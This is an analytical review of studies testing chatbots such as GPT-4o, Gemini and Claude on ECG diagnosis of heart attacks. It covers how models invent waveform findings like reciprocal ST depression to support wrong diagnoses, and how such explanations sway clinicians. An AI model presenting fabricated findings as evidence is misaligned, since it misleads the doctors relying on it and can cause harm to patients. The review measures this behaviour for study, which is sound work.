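GPT-4o diagnosed heart attacks too often and Gemini 2.5 too rarely, but neither model's answer depended much on whether the patient had one. Making GPT-4o more cautious would have reduced its false alarms but made it miss nearly as many real heart attacks. The two ChatGPT versions with likelihood ratios of 5 and 6.5 did distinguish patients with the disease from those without it, though both figures are based on very few people without it.

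### Why the studies disagree

Differences between models explain part of the disagreement. Three studies tested both ChatGPT 5.2 and a version of Gemini 3, and Gemini raised more false alarms in all three: 177 against 91 in Fribourg, 6 against 1 in the study by Akar and colleagues, and 76 against 28 in the study of children. The studies differed in their patients, questions and definitions of disease, so the consistent result probably reflects a real difference between the two models. The developers have since replaced every model in these studies, and the ranking may not hold for the newer models.

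The same model can also score very differently in different studies. Kokulu and colleagues measured a specificity of 54.4% for GPT-5, while Miranda and colleagues measured 83.3% for what they call ChatGPT 5.0. Differences between the patients don't explain the gap. In Miranda and colleagues' study, in Portugal, each patient's doctors had already called out the coronary team, so the harmless ECGs should have been harder to recognise than those of ordinary patients with chest pain, and specificity should have been lower.

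The wording of the question might explain it. Kokulu and colleagues asked about a STEMI, which a model could take as a question about raised ST segments, while Miranda and colleagues asked about an occluded artery. Akar and colleagues used a longer prompt that cast the model as an expert cardiologist and told it that no patient was at risk, which may have made it less likely to raise a false alarm out of caution. Each group used one wording throughout, so nobody can tell how much the wording mattered. An easy way to find out would be to give one model the same set of ECGs with each question in turn.

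Case mix has a large effect on the specificity of Queen of Hearts. It was 95.0% in Fribourg and 66.7% in the study by Akar and colleagues. In *Human vs Artificial Intelligence in Detecting Coronary Occlusions in ST-Elevation Myocardial Infarction*, Zimmerli, Dupre and colleagues (2026) found that it was 60% on 33 ECGs that had puzzled emergency doctors. Cardiologists scored between 50% and 70% on the same ECGs. A hospital that used the network only on its hardest cases would probably get a much lower specificity than the Fribourg figure.

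ChatGPT 5.2, by contrast, scored higher on the supposedly harder ECGs of Akar and colleagues (91.7%) than in Fribourg (62.4%). Chance could explain the difference, since the confidence interval around 91.7% just includes 62.4%. The score might also be higher because the 36 ECGs came from the online supplement to a 2013 paper, so they, or discussions of them, may have been in ChatGPT's training data. The Fribourg estimate, from 242 patients, deserves far more weight.

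Finally, the studies used different standards for a correct answer. Akar and colleagues asked whether there was an occlusion "causing a STEMI" but scored the answers by the state of the artery. A model that recognised an occlusion without enough ST elevation for a STEMI might have answered no and been scored as a miss. Miranda and colleagues asked whether an artery was occluded but counted any narrowing above 90% that needed urgent treatment as an occlusion, so some of the arteries ChatGPT "missed" may still have been open. ChatGPT's "yes" for their patient with a coronary spasm was counted as wrong, but it might have been correct when the ECG was recorded, because a spasm can close an artery for a few minutes and then relax.

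Kokulu and colleagues defined their controls as patients without a STEMI, which does not rule out an occlusion. If a few of the controls had one, some of the false alarms in GPT-5's 45.6% rate would not be false under the OMI definition. A great many controls would need to have had an occlusion to bring that rate down to the cardiologists' 7.7%, and the cardiologists assessed the same controls.

The Fribourg study has the most reliable reference standard for mimics, because imaging had excluded an obstructed artery in its patients. McArthur and McLaren show why this matters with the case of a 30-year-old whose doctors diagnosed myopericarditis. The patient had ultrasound scans of the heart but went home without an angiogram, a CT scan of the coronary arteries or a cardiac MRI. Stephen Smith reviewed the ECGs and thought the patient very probably had a blocked artery that had reopened. A study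 that relied on the discharge diagnosis would have counted a model's diagnosis of occlusion as a false positive, even though it might have been correct.

### A false diagnosis with true findings

All these studies count wrong diagnoses, but a model can make a wrong diagnosis without inventing a finding. Suppose a patient with pericarditis has ST elevation in the inferior leads and in V4 to V6, with a level ST segment in aVL. One model might describe all of this correctly and still conclude that an artery is blocked, which is an error of judgement. Another might reach the same diagnosis but also report reciprocal ST depression in aVL that isn't there. The Fribourg method would record one false call for each.

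Better instructions about pericarditis might help a model that describes the ECG correctly but misinterprets it. They could hurt a model that cannot detect the ST segment in aVL, because it might then invent PR depression to support a diagnosis of pericarditis.

Counting diagnoses also doesn't show whether a model invented findings when it answered correctly. Seki and colleagues found that an early version of GPT-4 could choose the right diagnosis and still describe the image wrongly. In the study by Akar and colleagues, ChatGPT 5.2 could therefore have misread the ST segments in any of the 11 cases where it correctly voted "no", and could have based its 13 correct "yes" votes on reciprocal depression that the tracings do not contain.

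Akar and colleagues told the chatbots to summarise the rhythm, ST segments, T waves and reciprocal changes before answering, which produced 360 summaries across 36 ECGs, two models and five readings. The researchers scored the yes-or-no answers and the confidence figures. An earlier comparison that they cite examined the chatbots' reasoning, but most accuracy studies stop at the diagnosis. A reader with the original ECGs and a ruler could check every mention of depression in aVL in the 360 summaries against leads I and III.

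## How invented findings are measured

Accuracy and specificity cannot detect invented findings, because whether a diagnosis is right does not determine whether the model described the ECG correctly.

*How Well Do Multimodal Models Reason on ECG Signals?* (Xu, Haresamudram and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of each kind of mismatch. Claude Opus 4.5 correctly diagnosed a heart attack on one ECG but cited "deep QS complexes", which are QRS complexes that consist only of a downward wave and are a sign of dead heart muscle. The ECG contained no such complexes, but an accuracy score would count the answer as a success. On another ECG, OpenTSLM, a language model trained on medical signals, correctly reported inverted T waves but did not connect them with left ventricular hypertrophy. An accuracy score would count this answer as a failure.

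Across the study's five model set-ups and four tasks, the correlation between diagnostic accuracy and the truth of the stated findings was only 0.18. The estimate is imprecise because there were so few set-ups and tasks, but it doesn't support using accuracy to measure whether findings are true. Researchers have instead asked clinicians to grade the models' explanations, scored the explanations against a rubric, checked them against the ECG signal, or removed the ECG to see what changes.

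### Clinicians grade the explanations

Lee, Yoo and colleagues (2025), in *Comparative Diagnostic Performance of a Multimodal Large Language Model*, tested GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro on 928 ECG images from a heart hospital in Multan, Pakistan. The number and categories of images match the collection that Seki and colleagues used. Of the images, 239 came from patients having a heart attack. The other 689 came from healthy people (284), patients with an abnormal heartbeat (233) and patients with a past heart attack (172).

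Each model chose one of five confidence levels, from "definitely not" to "definite", and had to name the abnormal leads and describe the changes in them. For both models, the cut-off that best separated heart attacks from the other images was "definite". GPT-4o chose "definite" for 36.4% of the heart attacks and 23.8% of the other images, a likelihood ratio of 1.5. Gemini 2.5 Pro chose it for 97.1% of the heart attacks and 93.8% of the other images, a ratio of 1.04. Gemini gave a lower level to only 43 of the 689 other images, so it must have reported a definite heart attack on at least 241 of the 284 healthy ECGs among them.

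An emergency specialist and a cardiologist then graded a sample of the explanations. They worked separately, agreed on 35 of GPT-4o's 40 explanations and 34 of Gemini's 37, and settled the rest by discussion.

| Model | Explanations | Correct | Partially correct | Completely incorrect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 40 | 2 | 15 | 23 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 37 | 12 | 5 | 20 |

The researchers randomly sampled 40 of GPT-4o's explanations, ten each from its detected heart attacks, correct negatives, false alarms and misses. Half therefore accompanied a right answer, but the clinicians fully accepted only two of the 40, so at least 18 of the 20 right answers had a flawed explanation. The clinicians judged 23 explanations completely incorrect, but the sample had only 20 wrong answers, so at least three right answers had a completely incorrect explanation. Gemini missed only seven heart attacks,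 so its sample had 20 right answers and 17 wrong ones. By the same reasoning, at least eight of its right answers had a flawed explanation, and at least three had a completely incorrect one.

The percentages do not apply to all of a model's answers, because the sample gave each outcome roughly equal weight. False alarms made up 70% of Gemini's answers but only 27% of its sample. Its 12 correct explanations would represent about 10% of all its answers if ten were for correct negatives and two for detected heart attacks, but about 26% if those numbers were reversed. The article gives only the totals, so a reader cannot tell which figure is closer.

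The clinicians also judged each explanation as a whole, so a rating of "completely incorrect" could mean that the model invented ST elevation, placed a real change in the wrong lead or drew a wrong conclusion from an accurate description. The prompt may have encouraged some of the errors, since its definition of "definite" listed "reciprocal changes" alongside ST elevation and Q waves, and a model leaning towards that rating could have copied the phrase.

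Four of the six researchers work for ARPI, which makes ECG Buddy, a dedicated ECG network that reached 97% accuracy in the same study. Their tie to the company is a reason to be cautious about the comparison between products, but it matters less for the audit, which covered only the chatbots.

*ECG-R1* reports a similar exercise in which four cardiologists rated several models' interpretations of 100 ECGs for factual accuracy on a scale of 1 to 5. GPT-5.1-Instant averaged 2.83, between "obvious errors" (2) and "some errors" (3). The average shows how bad the errors were, but not how many findings were invented or in which leads.

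### A rubric scores the evidence

Clinicians cannot read thousands of explanations for every new model, so the ECG-R1 paper used a language model to grade explanations against written rules. The test covered 2,381 ECGs. Two of the seven scores concern the evidence a model cites.

Lead Evidence Validity measures how well a model describes each lead, or group of neighbouring leads, that matters to the diagnosis. The model earns 2 points if it names the lead and describes the right change there, 1 if the description is partly right, and 0 if it leaves the lead out or describes it wrongly. The score is the average total per ECG, so it can exceed 2.

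ECG Feature Grounding runs from 0 to 100 and measures whether the interpretation names specific features, such as the PR interval, instead of using generic terms. An interpretation with no specific waveform references scores 0, one with incomplete references scores 50, and one that cites its findings explicitly and links them to the diagnosis scores 80. To score 100, an interpretation must cover every relevant feature.

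The main grader was DeepSeek-V3.1-Terminus, and the developers repeated the grading with another model, GLM-5. Where a cell has two figures, DeepSeek's comes first.

| Model | Diagnosis accuracy (DeepSeek) | Lead Evidence Validity | ECG Feature Grounding |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1-Instant | 31.5 | 1.92 / 1.64 | 47.3 / 54.5 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 13.4 | 0.74 / 0.72 | 30.1 / 38.8 |
| PULSE | 66.1 | 0.19 / 0.67 | 41.6 / 49.4 |
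| ECG-R1 | 80.3 | 5.81 / 4.66 | 80.6 / 87.0 |

GPT-5.1-Instant earned slightly fewer points per ECG than the rubric awards for correctly describing one important group of leads. Gemini 3 Pro earned less than half that. Both scores are poor, but neither measures how often the model invents findings, because the rubric gives zero points for both omissions and false statements. A model that invents ST depression in aVL loses the same points as one that never mentions aVL.

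PULSE had the lowest Lead Evidence Validity in the table but more than twice GPT-5.1-Instant's diagnosis accuracy. The cardiologists also rated it higher for factual accuracy, at 3.97 against 2.83. The developers describe its outputs as concise, so it probably scored badly on evidence because it wrote little rather than because it wrote falsehoods. Feature Grounding can instead give credit for invented findings. As worded, its definition counts "2 mm of ST depression in aVL" as a specific reference even if the segment is level, unless the grader notices a conflict with the reference text.

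The grader can detect only that kind of conflict, because its prompt contains the model's interpretation and a reference interpretation, but no ECG. If the reference omits a real but minor ST depression, the grader may mark a true statement as false. If the reference lists only "inferior infarct", the grader cannot determine whether the tracing showed reciprocal depression, and may accept a claim that it did because the two findings usually occur together. Grading with GLM-5 produced the same broad ranking as grading with DeepSeek, but this second grader does not remove the problem because it was given the same two texts.

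Graders can also disagree widely about one answer. *ECG-R1* reproduces a case in which a model correctly reported an irregular rhythm with a conduction delay, then added an inferior infarct, lateral ischaemia and disease of the left main coronary artery, all of them wrong according to DeepSeek. DeepSeek split the answer into four claims and accepted one. GPT-4o grouped the claims into two items and gave each at least partial credit. Diagnosis accuracy is the share of items with any credit, so the answer scored 25% with DeepSeek and 100% with GPT-4o. GPT-4o had noted that the infarct was "less clear", but the false infarction did not lower the model's score.

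Selivanov and colleagues similarly used a model as a judge for ECG-LLM. One of their scores comes closer to measuring invention because it is based on whether the generated findings are supported by, or compatible with, the reference report. They call it "specificity", although it is not the specificity of a diagnostic test. They recommend the judge for screening and comparing models but say it cannot replace a cardiologist's review.

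### Software checks each claim against the signal

Xu and colleagues avoid the reference text by going back to the voltages. Their system, ECG_ReasonEval, separates what a model says about the tracing from what it concludes, and checks the statements about the tracing in four steps:

1. A language model, Claude Opus 4.5, splits the explanation into separate findings that can be tested, such as "ST elevation > 0.1 mV in V1".
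2. A neural network trained to find the boundaries of each wave marks where the P wave, QRS complex and T wave begin and end. The system uses these marks to calculate intervals, heights and the average ST deviation in each lead.
3. Claude writes a short program to test each finding and runs it on the recording, which has 5,000 voltages per lead. If the program crashes, Claude corrects it and tries again.
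4. The program returns "true" or "false" for each finding.

A separate part of the system checks the reasoning. It deletes the diagnosis from the explanation, searches a database of published diagnostic criteria for the closest match, and records whether that match belongs to the correct diagnosis. An explanation whose findings are all invented can still pass this check if they are the textbook findings for the correct diagnosis.

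To test the checker's reliability, the researchers first ran it on cardiologists' notes. They took 1,000 ECGs with notes from a public hospital collection, used a tenth to adjust the checker and tested it on the rest. It verified 83.0% of the cardiologists' findings, and every finding in 66.9% of the notes. They then reversed the descriptions, changing "elevation" to "depression" or "wide" to "narrow", and the checker still accepted every finding in 12.4% of the altered notes.

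Physicians reviewed the notes that had failed during adjustment and attributed 63% of the failures to small errors in locating the waves, such as a QRS complex measured at 121 milliseconds where the limit was 120. In another 17%, they agreed with the program rather than the cardiologist. One note described flattened ST segments in the limb leads, which the reviewers thought were interference. Human readers also report changes that are not there, so a model's invention rate means little without a human rate to compare it with.

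The table gives each model's lowest and highest results across four tasks: diagnosis codes from hospital records, and questions about diagnosis, rhythm and waveform shape.

| Source of the findings | Findings verified | Explanations with every finding verified |
|---|---|---|
| Cardiologists' notes | 83% | 67% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, from a plotted ECG | 63–67% | 15–16% |
| Claude Opus 4.5, from a plotted ECG | 52–59% | 3–6% |
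| Claude Opus 4.5, from the voltages as numbers | 53–66% | 2–9% |
| OpenTSLM | 52–62% | 7–30% |
| QoQ-Med | 46–69% | 0–25% |

The last column exaggerates the gap between models and cardiologists if the models write longer explanations. When each finding has a 65% chance of passing, an explanation with two findings passes in full 42% of the time, and one with five passes 12% of the time. Comparing the share of individual findings that pass is fairer, and the models still do clearly worse.

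A finding that fails the check is not always false, because the checker rejects some true findings and accepts some false ones. If it accepts a share *s* of true findings and a share *f* of false ones, and a share *t* of the model's findings are true, the share it verifies is

v = s·t + f·(1 − t), which gives t = (v − f) / (s − f).

For Gemini 3.1 Pro, v is about 0.65. If s is 0.83, based on the cardiologists' notes, and f is 0.12, based on the reversed notes, then t is about 0.75, and roughly a quarter of the model's findings would be false. The true value of f is probably higher, because a reversed note passed only if all its findings did. If f were 0.30, about a third of the model's findings would be false. These are rough estimates, since the checker may handle a model's wording better or worse than a cardiologist's.

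Claude was both the checker and one of the models under test, but this doesn't seem to have helped it. Its checking programs had to run on the actual voltages, and its explanations from plotted ECGs did worse than Gemini's. Claude's text states the diagnosis before the evidence, and partly for this reason Xu and colleagues conclude that it predicts the diagnosis first and then invents reasons for it. The invented QS complexes are consistent with that conclusion, but sentence order is weak evidence of processing order.

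ECG_ReasonEval is the most direct published method because it compares a model's words with the patient's own tracing. Its results do not yet settle the question of false heart attacks, because the tests did not single out mimics and the results combine every kind of finding, from heart rate to T-wave shape. A model's reports of reciprocal depression could be much more or much less reliable than the average.

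### Taking the ECG away or swapping it

Researchers can also test for invented findings without measuring the tracing. They keep the question and the patient's history the same, but remove the ECG or replace it with another patient's. If the output does not change, the model was not using the ECG.

Liang and colleagues state the test formally. They compare a model's average error with the right ECG (R₊), with the ECG of a patient who had a different outcome (R₋), and with no ECG (R₀). The ECG helps only if

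R₊ < R₋ and R₊ < R₀.

The researchers call it "ECG neglect" when a model predicts no better with the right ECG than with no ECG or another patient's ECG. They call it "ECG confusion" when the model predicts better with the right ECG than with none, but no better than with another patient's. Testing only with the ECG removed would miss confusion, because the improvement would look like evidence that the model was reading the tracing. MedGemma showed ECG confusion in their tests.

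The same experiments show how a good accuracy score can hide this. Standard fine-tuning raised Qwen3.5-4B's balanced accuracy in predicting admission to intensive care to 74.7%. The fine-tuned model scored 73.8% with the wrong ECG and 74.7% with none, so it had learned to use the patient's records rather than the ECG. Asadi and colleagues found a similar pattern in benchmarks of questions about images. For every model and benchmark they tested, the accuracy without images was greater than the accuracy the images added.

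Both of those results concern answers rather than descriptions. Selivanov and colleagues examined the text ECG-LLM wrote. When they gave it no recording, it responded with a request for one instead of a diagnosis, and when they gave it random noise, its output stopped making clinical sense. They report no counts, and passing this test does not show that a model describes real ECGs accurately. Random noise is also an easier test than another patient's tracing would be, because it looks nothing like an ECG.

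To test for invented findings, a researcher could attach the same case story to two sets of ECGs, one with measured ST depression in aVL and one without, and count how often the model reports depression there. If it does so for 60% of the first set and 58% of the second, its reports give almost no information about whether the depression is present. The likelihood ratio for the reported finding is 60/58, or about 1.03. Swapping the ECGs shows whether the model's description depends on the tracing, but the researcher still has to measure the ST segments to know which statements are false.

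### A rate for invented reciprocal depression

The methods above either mix invented findings with other errors or do not concentrate on mimics. A more direct measure would take the ECGs of patients with mimics, collect every answer in which the model diagnosed a heart attack, and calculate

rate = (diagnoses citing reciprocal ST depression that the measured ST levels contradict) / (all heart-attack diagnoses on mimics).

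Suppose the ST segment is 1.0 mm above the baseline in lead I and 0.5 mm above it in lead III. Because aVL is half the difference between them, its level must be

aVL = (1.0 − 0.5) / 2 = +0.25 mm.

If the model diagnoses an inferior infarction and cites reciprocal depression in aVL, the claim is false and the answer counts towards the rate. A sensible study would define depression in advance, for example as at least 0.5 mm below the baseline. Even if the measurements in leads I and III were each wrong by 0.5 mm in the direction that lowers aVL, aVL could be no lower than −0.25 mm, so the claim would still be false.

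Whether a reported ST depression is invented depends on the lead. In the same patient, the ST segment must be at +1.5 mm in lead II and +1.0 mm in aVF, but at −1.25 mm in aVR, so "ST depression in aVR" would be true. This pattern is expected in pericarditis, which can mimic a heart attack. A researcher who searched the answers only for the words "ST depression" would count a correct description of pericarditis as an invention. Claims about V1 to V6 need direct measurement because those leads cannot be calculated from the limb leads.

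Some answers will say "reciprocal changes are present" without naming a lead. The strictest fair rule would count this claim as false only if no lead other than aVR shows depression. The researcher also has to recognise denials, such as "no reciprocal depression", and decide how to treat hedged statements, such as "possible subtle depression". Two people could code a sample of the answers to check that the rules work.

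The rate's numerator would exclude real ST depression that a model wrongly calls reciprocal, as it might in a patient with left ventricular hypertrophy. This exclusion is useful because better measurement would not correct the error.

Two models with the same specificity can have very different rates of invented findings. If each diagnoses a heart attack on 40 of 100 mimics, both have a specificity of 60%. If the first cites non-existent reciprocal depression in 20 of its 40 false diagnoses and the second never does, their rates are 50% and 0%. A doctor could check the second model's reasoning against the tracing and might catch its mistake, while the first model gives false evidence for half of its errors.

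A model could get a low rate by giving no reasons or by never mentioning reciprocal depression, so the rate should appear next to the share of real reciprocal depressions that the model reports in patients who do have a blocked artery. Giving the number of invented depressions per 100 mimics, which is 20 for the first model, would also help. If a later version falsely diagnosed only four of 100 mimics and invented a depression in two of those four, its rate would still be 50%, but the number per 100 mimics would have fallen from 20 to two.

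None of the studies discussed so far reports this rate. Akar and colleagues designed their structured prompt partly to reduce hallucination, but do not report whether the resulting descriptions of reciprocal changes were true. Xu and colleagues' software already calculates the ST deviation in each lead, so running it on a collection of mimics could produce the rate.

### Repeated readings are not extra patients

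In many studies, a model reads each ECG several times. The repeated readings show how much its answers vary, but they are not independent cases, because whatever makes an ECG easy or hard to read affects every reading of it. In Mercor's test, for example, all 30 readings were of one patient's ECG.

With several ECGs, a standard formula from survey statistics estimates how much the repeats add. If *N* ECGs are each read *m* times, and ρ is the correlation between readings of the same ECG, the readings carry about as much information as

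N·m / (1 + (m − 1)·ρ)

different ECGs read once each. Akar and colleagues collected 180 readings per model, five for each of 36 ECGs. Using Fleiss' kappa as an approximation to ρ, ChatGPT 5.2's readings (0.49) were worth about 61 separate ECGs and Gemini 3 Pro's (0.24) about 92. More repeats would have helped less and less. However often ChatGPT read those 36 ECGs, the total could not have exceeded 36/0.49, or about 73. For a model that always gives the same answer, ρ is 1 and every reading after the first adds nothing.

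The 180 readings include five for each patient, so treating them as separate patients would make the confidence intervals much too narrow. Akar and colleagues avoided this in their main analysis by taking a majority vote of each patient's readings. In a secondary analysis, they kept all the readings but randomly sampled whole ECGs, so that each patient's five readings stayed together. Whole-ECG sampling would suit the proposed rate better than a majority vote, because a doctor sees the text of a single reading and five different descriptions have no obvious majority.

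The number of different mimics a model misdiagnoses limits how precisely its rate of invented findings can be estimated. If the true rate is near 50%, a margin of 10 percentage points either way requires about 96 false diagnoses, each on a different patient's ECG. If written explanations were available for the false diagnoses in the Fribourg study, the margins would be about 12 points for Claude Opus 4.5, 10 for ChatGPT 5.2 and 7 for Gemini 3.

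## What a false reading does to a clinician's decision

A chatbot that answers "STEMI, with reciprocal ST depression in aVL" gives the doctor a diagnosis and a reason to believe it. If the model wrote the reason only because it fits the diagnosis, the doctor may mistake it for independent evidence. *CARE-ECG* (2026), which describes a system for explaining ECGs, calls invented waveform findings especially harmful because they look like confident explanations. A model that is usually right is not necessarily safer in this respect. *Right Answer, Wrong Reason* (2026) found that models' answers to clinical questions often depended less on the stated reasons when the answers were correct than when they were incorrect.

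### Counting one opinion twice

A doctor might see a young man with chest pain whose ST elevation looks like early repolarisation, and put the probability of a heart attack at 5%, or odds of 1 to 19. If GPT-5 then answers "STEMI" without giving reasons, and the likelihood ratio of 1.9 from the study by Kokulu and colleagues holds for this patient, the probability rises to 9%.

Now suppose that the answer also mentions reciprocal ST depression. For real ST depression, the likelihood ratio that Brady and colleagues found in patients without confounding conditions was 0.69/0.07, or 9.9. A doctor who takes the finding as a separate observation multiplies by that as well:

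1/19 × 1.9 × 9.9 = 0.99, a probability of about 50%.

The last step is valid only if the model's report of depression depends on the tracing. Suppose that, among patients in whom it diagnoses a STEMI, the model reports reciprocal depression at the same rate *r* in those who have a STEMI and those who do not. The likelihood ratio of the reported finding is then *r*/*r* = 1, whether *r* is 10% or 100%, so the probability should stay at 9% instead of rising to 50%.

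A real model may fall somewhere between measuring and inventing. Let *a* be the probability that it reports the depression when the tracing contains it, and *b* the probability that it reports it when the tracing does not. With Brady and colleagues' figures, the likelihood ratio of the report is

LR = (0.69*a* + 0.31*b*) / (0.07*a* + 0.93*b*).

The table applies this to the same patient without using the model's diagnosis. The values of *a* and *b* are assumed, because nobody has measured them for any chatbot.

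| Reports a real depression (*a*) | Invents one (*b*) | Likelihood ratio | Probability, starting from 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 9.9 | 34% |
| 90% | 10% | 4.2 | 18% |
| 90% | 30% | 2.1 | 10% |
| 90% | 60% | 1.3 | 6% |
| 80% | 80% | 1.0 | 5% |

If a model invents ST depression on only one in ten tracings without it, the finding loses more than half its diagnostic value. Most patients without an infarction have no ST depression, so even a low rate of invention produces more invented depressions than real ones among them.

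Double counting can also happen with a true finding. If a cardiologist diagnoses a STEMI because lead aVL shows ST depression, a colleague should not add the full weight of that finding again, because it already contributed to the diagnosis. A colleague who does is at least exaggerating real evidence.

### An invented depression can rule out the right diagnosis

In a patient with pericarditis, a false report of ST depression in aVL may also lead the clinician to rule out the correct diagnosis. Bischof (2015), in *ST depression in lead aVL differentiates inferior ST-elevation myocardial infarction from pericarditis*, compared 154 patients who had inferior STEMIs with 49 who had pericarditis and some inferior ST elevation. All 154 STEMI patients had at least 0.25 mm of ST depression in aVL, and none of the pericarditis patients did. Even if specificity is 91%, the lower end of its confidence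 interval, the likelihood ratio is about 11. Twenty of the 49 pericarditis patients had enough inferior ST elevation to qualify for emergency treatment, so the reading of aVL could have determined whether they received it.

The real figure is probably less than perfect. Pericarditis has no definitive test, so the study relied largely on the treating doctors' diagnoses, and only three of the 49 patients had a catheterisation. A doctor who already believed that depression in aVL excludes pericarditis would rarely have diagnosed pericarditis in a patient with that finding.

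Some experts do apply the finding that strictly. In one case on Dr. Smith's ECG Blog, a cardiologist suspected pericarditis because the ST elevation was widespread and the pain was sharp and worse on breathing. According to the post, it "cannot be pericarditis" because aVL showed reciprocal depression. Stephen Smith also co-wrote the 2015 study. Teaching material for non-specialists gives the finding similar weight. Patient Care Online's *Reciprocal Change Supports STEMI Dx* lists reciprocal change as the tool or finding that best confirms a STEMI. A doctor who has learned this rule well is therefore more likely to be misled by an invented ST depression than one who has never heard of the rule.

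### Wrong readings from older software

ECG machines have printed automatic diagnoses for decades, and researchers have studied what happens when the printout is wrong. In *The effect of erroneous computer interpretation of ECGs on resident decision making*, Southern and Arnsten (2009) gave 105 doctors in training a short case and one ECG. Some copies carried a false computer reading of "ACUTE MI" (myocardial infarction), and the others had no reading. *Article review* (2010), a blog summary of the trial, reports that the patient had pericarditis and a normal catheterisation, so the ECG resembled a heart attack the patient was not having.

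Of the doctors who saw the false reading, 30% recommended urgent treatment to reopen an artery, compared with 10% of the others. The two groups nevertheless classified the ECG similarly (p = 0.62). Among the 48 doctors who thought the ECG showed ischaemia or infarction, 54% of those who saw the false reading recommended the treatment, compared with 25% of those who did not. The false reading seems to have made doctors more willing to act on what they already thought the ECG showed. The trial used a single ECG at teaching conferences, but its results are a good reason to measure what doctors do with a chatbot's answer as well as how they read the ECG.

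In a later experiment, reported in *The Role of Computerized Diagnostic Proposals* (2017), a single correct suggestion did make ECG readers more accurate, and a single incorrect one made them substantially less accurate. The readers' confidence was a poor guide to their accuracy.

Outside experiments, some wrong readings have led to wrong treatment. *Erroneous computer-based interpretations of atrial fibrillation and atrial flutter* examined 988 Swedish primary-care patients in whom software had diagnosed one of these rhythm disorders. The diagnosis was false in 89 patients, and doctors failed to correct it in 36. Twelve patients received anticoagulants they did not need. *Black Box Warning* cites another study in which doctors accepted about a quarter of such false readings.

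Doctors often override the software. They changed about 30% of the automatic reports in *Factors associated with physician modifications to automated ECG interpretations*, which covered 159,630 ECGs. Doctors with under 15 years' experience changed 24.7%, and those with 16 to 23 years changed 41.5%. The figures don't show how many of the unchanged reports were wrong.

### Doctors and language models

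An emergency specialist's own ECG reading is usually better than the chatbot's. Umit and colleagues compared ten emergency specialists with ECG Reader-GPT, a customised GPT model, on 72 ECGs from emergency patients. The specialists read each ECG first without clinical information and then with the patient's history, and the model did the same in ten separate sessions. Two cardiologists scored all the answers without knowing their source. The specialists were correct on 77% of the ECGs without the history and 79% with it, compared with 24% and 27% for ECG Reader-GPT.

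The same product had done much better in a slightly earlier test that used multiple-choice questions. *Task-specific versus general-purpose AI models* (2025) reported that it was about as accurate as experienced emergency specialists, and more accurate on rhythm disorders. Catherine Burger, who summarised the paper for the site JournalFeed, notes that the model's training may have included the book the questions came from. The results on real patients are therefore a better guide to practice.

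Umit and colleagues had the doctors and the model work separately, so their study shows how much worse a specialist could do by deferring to the model, but not how often one would defer. Trials with other kinds of cases suggest that many doctors do. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, released in 2025, gave 44 doctors six invented cases and the option of consulting GPT-4o. For one group, GPT-4o's advice contained deliberate, clinically significant errors. According to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, that group reasoned significantly worse, although every participant had completed a 20-hour course on AI.

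A wrong suggestion can make clinicians much less accurate even when it comes with no explanation. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms after being shown ratings that supposedly came from an AI system. When the suggested rating was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones. The review found no direct test of whether a language model's fluent prose increases this deference.

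The closest evidence on supporting reasons comes from dermatology. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026), 46 doctors first answered multiple-choice questions alone. They then saw the answer from CORA, a system built on Llama-4 Scout, with the passages it cited from guidelines and a textbook. The doctors judged whether each passage supported CORA's answer and could then change their own.

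Overall, the system raised doctors' accuracy from 70.8% to 82.6%. They corrected 110 wrong answers and changed 23 right ones to wrong ones. In 48 decisions, the doctor had been right and CORA was wrong. Doctors kept their own answer in 23 of the 25 decisions where they thought none of the passages supported CORA, but in only 8 of the 23 where they thought at least one did.

Those groups are small, and the researchers did not assign the apparent support at random. The doctors judged the cited passages after seeing CORA's answer, so a doctor who was already persuaded may have judged them more generously. Still, the gap between 92% and 35% is large, and it is consistent with apparent evidence doing harm beyond that of the wrong answer. *AI Consilium* (2026) cites a similar finding by Umerenkov and colleagues, in which explanations written by a language model made doctors more likely to agree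 with its diagnoses, even though the explanations contained significant errors.

*The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026), a randomised trial of 101 American radiologists, found otherwise. The radiologists were given 20 cases with either no help or one of three kinds of advice from GPT-4. The table shows how often their diagnosis matched GPT-4's when GPT-4 was wrong. The ranges depend on whether GPT-4's explanation was also wrong.

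| Advice from GPT-4 | Radiologists who gave the same wrong diagnosis |
|---|---|
| One diagnosis, little or no explanation | 25.0–30.6% |
| One diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning | 30.4% |
| Five ranked diagnoses, each briefly justified | 63.3–80.0% |

Step-by-step reasoning added little or no harm when GPT-4's diagnosis was wrong. Overall, radiologists who received it were 12.2 percentage points more accurate than those without AI. Spitzer and colleagues think the reasoning helped radiologists spot GPT-4's mistakes. However, the radiologists had no time limit, and a wrong explanation did not seem to make them less likely to accept a correct diagnosis. When GPT-4's diagnosis was right but its step-by-step explanation was wrong, 94.0% gave the same diagnosis, compared with 90.8% when the explanation was also right.

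Warnings about a model's reliability may help doctors. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 doctors saw advice from ChatGPT-5.1 that contained serious errors in three of six cases, far more than in ordinary use. Doctors who also saw the model's usual accuracy and a traffic-light rating of each answer scored 7.6 percentage points higher than those who didn't. The rating averaged the verdicts of three models from different families, so it might have failed on Mercor's normal ECG, which models from four companies all reported as an emergency.

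An invented ECG finding probably adds to the harm of a wrong diagnosis, but this is unproven. A direct trial would show doctors ECGs that mimic a heart attack, with no AI reading, the reading "STEMI", or the reading "STEMI, reciprocal ST depression in aVL", and count how often they call the catheterisation team.

### False activation against missed occlusion

A false activation usually leads to angiography, an invasive procedure that can cause bleeding, kidney damage from the dye and, rarely, a stroke. Cooper and colleagues studied 304 call-outs, of which 118 were false, and cardiologists cancelled only four of those 118 after troponin tests. Eighty-seven of the 118 patients had no procedure to open or bypass an artery. Eighteen had one or more arteries opened with a catheter and 12 had bypass surgery, though many of these procedures may have been reasonable treatment for long-standing disease.

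Anticoagulants and antiplatelet drugs help a patient with a blocked artery, but Bischof warns that they can cause bleeding into the sac around the heart in a patient with pericarditis. Most of the models in Mercor's test recommended aspirin and anticoagulants for a man with a normal ECG.
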